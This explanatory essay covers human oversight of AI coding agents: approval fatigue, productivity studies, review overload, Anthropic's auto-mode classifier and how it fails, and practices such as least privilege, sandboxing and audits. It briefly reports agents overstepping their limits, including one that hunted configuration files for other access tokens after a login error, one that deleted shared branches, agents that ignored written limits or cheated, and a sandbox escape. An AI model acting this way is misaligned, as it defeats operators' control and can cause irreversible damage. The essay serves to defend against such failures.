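A programmer who delegates a job to an agent can approve every command before it runs, or let the agent work unwatched and review only the finished patch. Many users move towards the second approach as they gain experience. They may lose less protection than it seems, because people who approve every command catch few of the dangerous ones.

### What experienced users do

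Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding harness. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

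Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate doesn't show how watchful they are, because someone who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it. A user who turns approval off has to interrupt instead, and so will interrupt more without being any more attentive. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work.

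### Learned trust or fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures alone don't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user should still approve 99.9% of them.

A controlled test gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

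Fatigue could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why 83% approved the command early on. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose. The drop may also partly reflect who reached the later requests, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check.

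The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan is short, and the user usually has an opinion about it. So people still seem willing to judge an agent's work, even if they give little thought to individual commands.

Users are probably giving agents more freedom partly because they have learned to trust them. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But convenience also plays a part. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A rule that broad lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it applies equally to a harmless script and to one that wipes a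 database.

### Misjudging the time saved

People who work with an agent can also misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers that randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took about two hours each, in projects where the developers had an average of five years' experience.

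The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

The slowdown result is dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no change.

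METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks probably makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting the time for each task, because they did other work while they waited.

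METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more. An operator who wants to know whether delegation saves time should record how long the work takes, including review, rather than ask staff for their impressions.

### More code than reviewers can read

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, though AI may not account for all of this rise. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% increase.

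The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the reviews changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

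Because the total grew, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so the reviewers didn't do less work. The number without such a comment quadrupled.

The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. Developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice, and they may notice fewer faults if they read the code less closely. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the increase when a developer adopted AI was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

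Review is under strain elsewhere too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software vendor, showing that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

A minority of prolific contributors may account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many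 agents.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the code that nobody reads.

### Whether supervision wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. It starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet must still take over in the rare, difficult cases.

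The user of an agent has to get a job done and guard against harm at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so a tired user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. The user also gets less practice at the work itself and gradually loses the skill to judge it. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, they may reward output that is easy to approve over output that is correct.

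*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) directly supports the claim about shortcuts. Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the habit may be more common there than elsewhere. The claim about lost skill relies largely on studies of older automation and of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the effect on training is a prediction.

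Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Better-designed decisions | People review a complete piece of work instead of each command |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors test whether reviewers still notice mistakes |
| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI |
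| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the work |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to supervising agents. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They say better tools would help, but no interface can substitute for rest when a reviewer is tired. They also acknowledge that users may dislike the added friction, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

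### The case for fewer interruptions

Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring them to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks any command that isn't on a list of safe ones and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

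In the test with 1,053 people, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a tester as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

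Mitchell and colleagues also don't defend approval of every command, and would reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement. They would give people the time and training to make those decisions well. Anthropic relies more on the classifier and on users who step in when they see a problem. The firm could combine the two approaches by checking ordinary commands automatically and having a rested programmer make the few decisions that could do serious harm.

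### Before the run starts

The programmer can help prevent failures caused by vague requests by writing down what the agent may change, what it must leave alone and when it should stop. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, the user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name.

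The instructions for fixing the double charge could limit the agent to the payment code and its tests, and require it to stop and report if the fix needs a database change. Similar instructions eliminated unrequested actions in one experiment with Claude Code, and eliminated cheating in an experiment by Ozer and Nti.

Written limits fail if the agent loses or ignores them, as Summer Yue's agent probably did with her email. The harness should therefore enforce the most important stopping conditions. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A limit on time or spending would stop an agent that keeps running without making progress.

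Asking the agent for a plan first lets programmers apply their judgement at the stage where they seem most willing to do so. But a plan doesn't prove what the agent later did, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers sometimes treat it as if it did.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires, through credentials created for that agent. It helps when the agent meets an obstacle and looks for a way around it, as at PocketOS. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. With separate credentials, the firm can also see which changes the agent made and cut off its access without locking out a programmer.

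The evidence for restricting an agent's access comes from incidents rather than trials, but it is persuasive because an agent can't delete a database by mistake if its token doesn't allow deletion. People grant broad access because narrow access is inconvenient, and a token may allow more than its owner thinks. Some jobs also need dangerous access, since an agent can't repair live records without permission to change them.

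A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits the damage from mistakes that the instructions and permissions didn't prevent. It is especially useful when an agent changes something shared as if it were a test copy. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also fail to contain a capable agent, as OpenAI's did before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

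Backups and version control make many of the remaining mistakes reversible, but they can't recall an email or a leaked customer list. The firm should keep its backups where the agent can't reach them and practise restoring from one. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface are irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 calls would still include 1.6 irreversible ones on average.

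### While the agent works

The firm can reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic's default rules for blocking actions are a reasonable starting list. They cover actions that:

- destroy data for good or send it outside the organisation;
- weaken security, for example by turning off logging;
- rely on code, credentials or services that the agent has no reason to trust;
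- bypass review or affect other people's work.

At the billing firm, refunds, changes to the live database and releases to customers would all need approval.

Fewer approval requests should reduce fatigue, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A request for a serious action should therefore look different from a routine one and show what will change, how many customers it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking the approver what assumption the approval depends on. These ideas seem sensible, but they need testing with agents.

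An automatic check can handle the other commands, although it will miss some dangerous ones. In tests, an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Clearer instructions might prevent some of these errors.

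Anthropic advises against substituting the classifier for careful human review of high-stakes systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but switches back to manual review for work that affects other teams.

A run can head in the wrong direction through steps that are each harmless, so approving individual actions won't catch the problem. The programmer can also set checkpoints, perhaps after the agent has reproduced the double charge and again after it has proposed a repair. Users most often interrupt to supply context or a correction, which supports using checkpoints. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

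A checkpoint is most useful at the end of a stage, when there is something complete to judge. Vasudev and colleagues found that interruptions in the first steps could derail runs that were going well. Checkpoints also delay the work if nobody is available to review it, and a programmer who supervises four agents has to recall what each was doing. Saving the code at every checkpoint lets the firm return to a clean version if the next stage goes wrong.

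### After the run

Independent tests and human review guard against the ordinary failure, a patch that doesn't work or that the firm shouldn't accept. The firm needs review as well as tests because maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. A test is independent only if the agent can't change it and didn't write it to suit its own patch. The reviewer should have nothing to gain from a quick approval.

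Before reading the agent's explanation, the reviewer can write down what a good repair would do, such as returning the first payment's receipt when a customer clicks twice. The reviewer is then less likely to accept a bad repair because its explanation is fluent. AI can also help people navigate a large patch. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention.

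Review stops working when patches arrive faster than people can read them, as happened at He and colleagues' company. It also comes too late to prevent harm outside the patch, such as a deleted database.

The firm can audit a random sample of the runs it accepts without review. The auditor compares the agent's summary with the record of its actions and looks for harm that the tests wouldn't detect. A small audit can measure common failures but may easily miss rare ones, so the firm should audit a larger share of the work where a failure would do more harm.

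Audits can also test the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's dangerous commands served as such a test and revealed inattention that a 97% approval rate alone couldn't prove. Another warning sign is that review time falls while the approval rate stays the same. However, if managers use these figures to judge employees, people may learn to appear careful without checking the work properly.

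Reviewing an incident can stop the same weakness from causing harm again. The review should establish what access the agent had and which safeguard was missing, rather than rely on the agent's explanation of why it acted. Anthropic used its incident log to illustrate what auto mode should block, and drew the 52 test cases from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic doesn't report whether incidents became rarer afterward.

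Near misses belong in the log too, because a blocked deletion can reveal the same weakness as a completed one. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, according to Anthropic. Incident reviews can't cover failures that nobody notices. They also do little good if the findings don't reach the people in charge, which was part of the problem at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion.

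### Widening permissions

If audits keep finding good work, the firm can give the agent more freedom, one class of task at a time. This guards against trusting the agent with one kind of task because it did well on another, such as letting it issue refunds because it has done well on invoice layouts.

Complex tasks can get less human supervision than simple ones. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Either way, an operator that wants its riskiest work supervised more closely has to arrange it.

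The firm could start by having a programmer read every patch to its internal reports. After 30 patches without a serious fault, the programmer could read only a sample. The failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, which may be acceptable for internal reports but not for payments. The firm should return to closer review when the model, harness or codebase changes.

An agent's record under close supervision can overstate its reliability, because the programmer's corrections contributed to the results. The firm should therefore log how often she had to step in, and audit more runs just after it removes a check. Progress toward less supervision may be slower outside software, since an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can be hard to verify.
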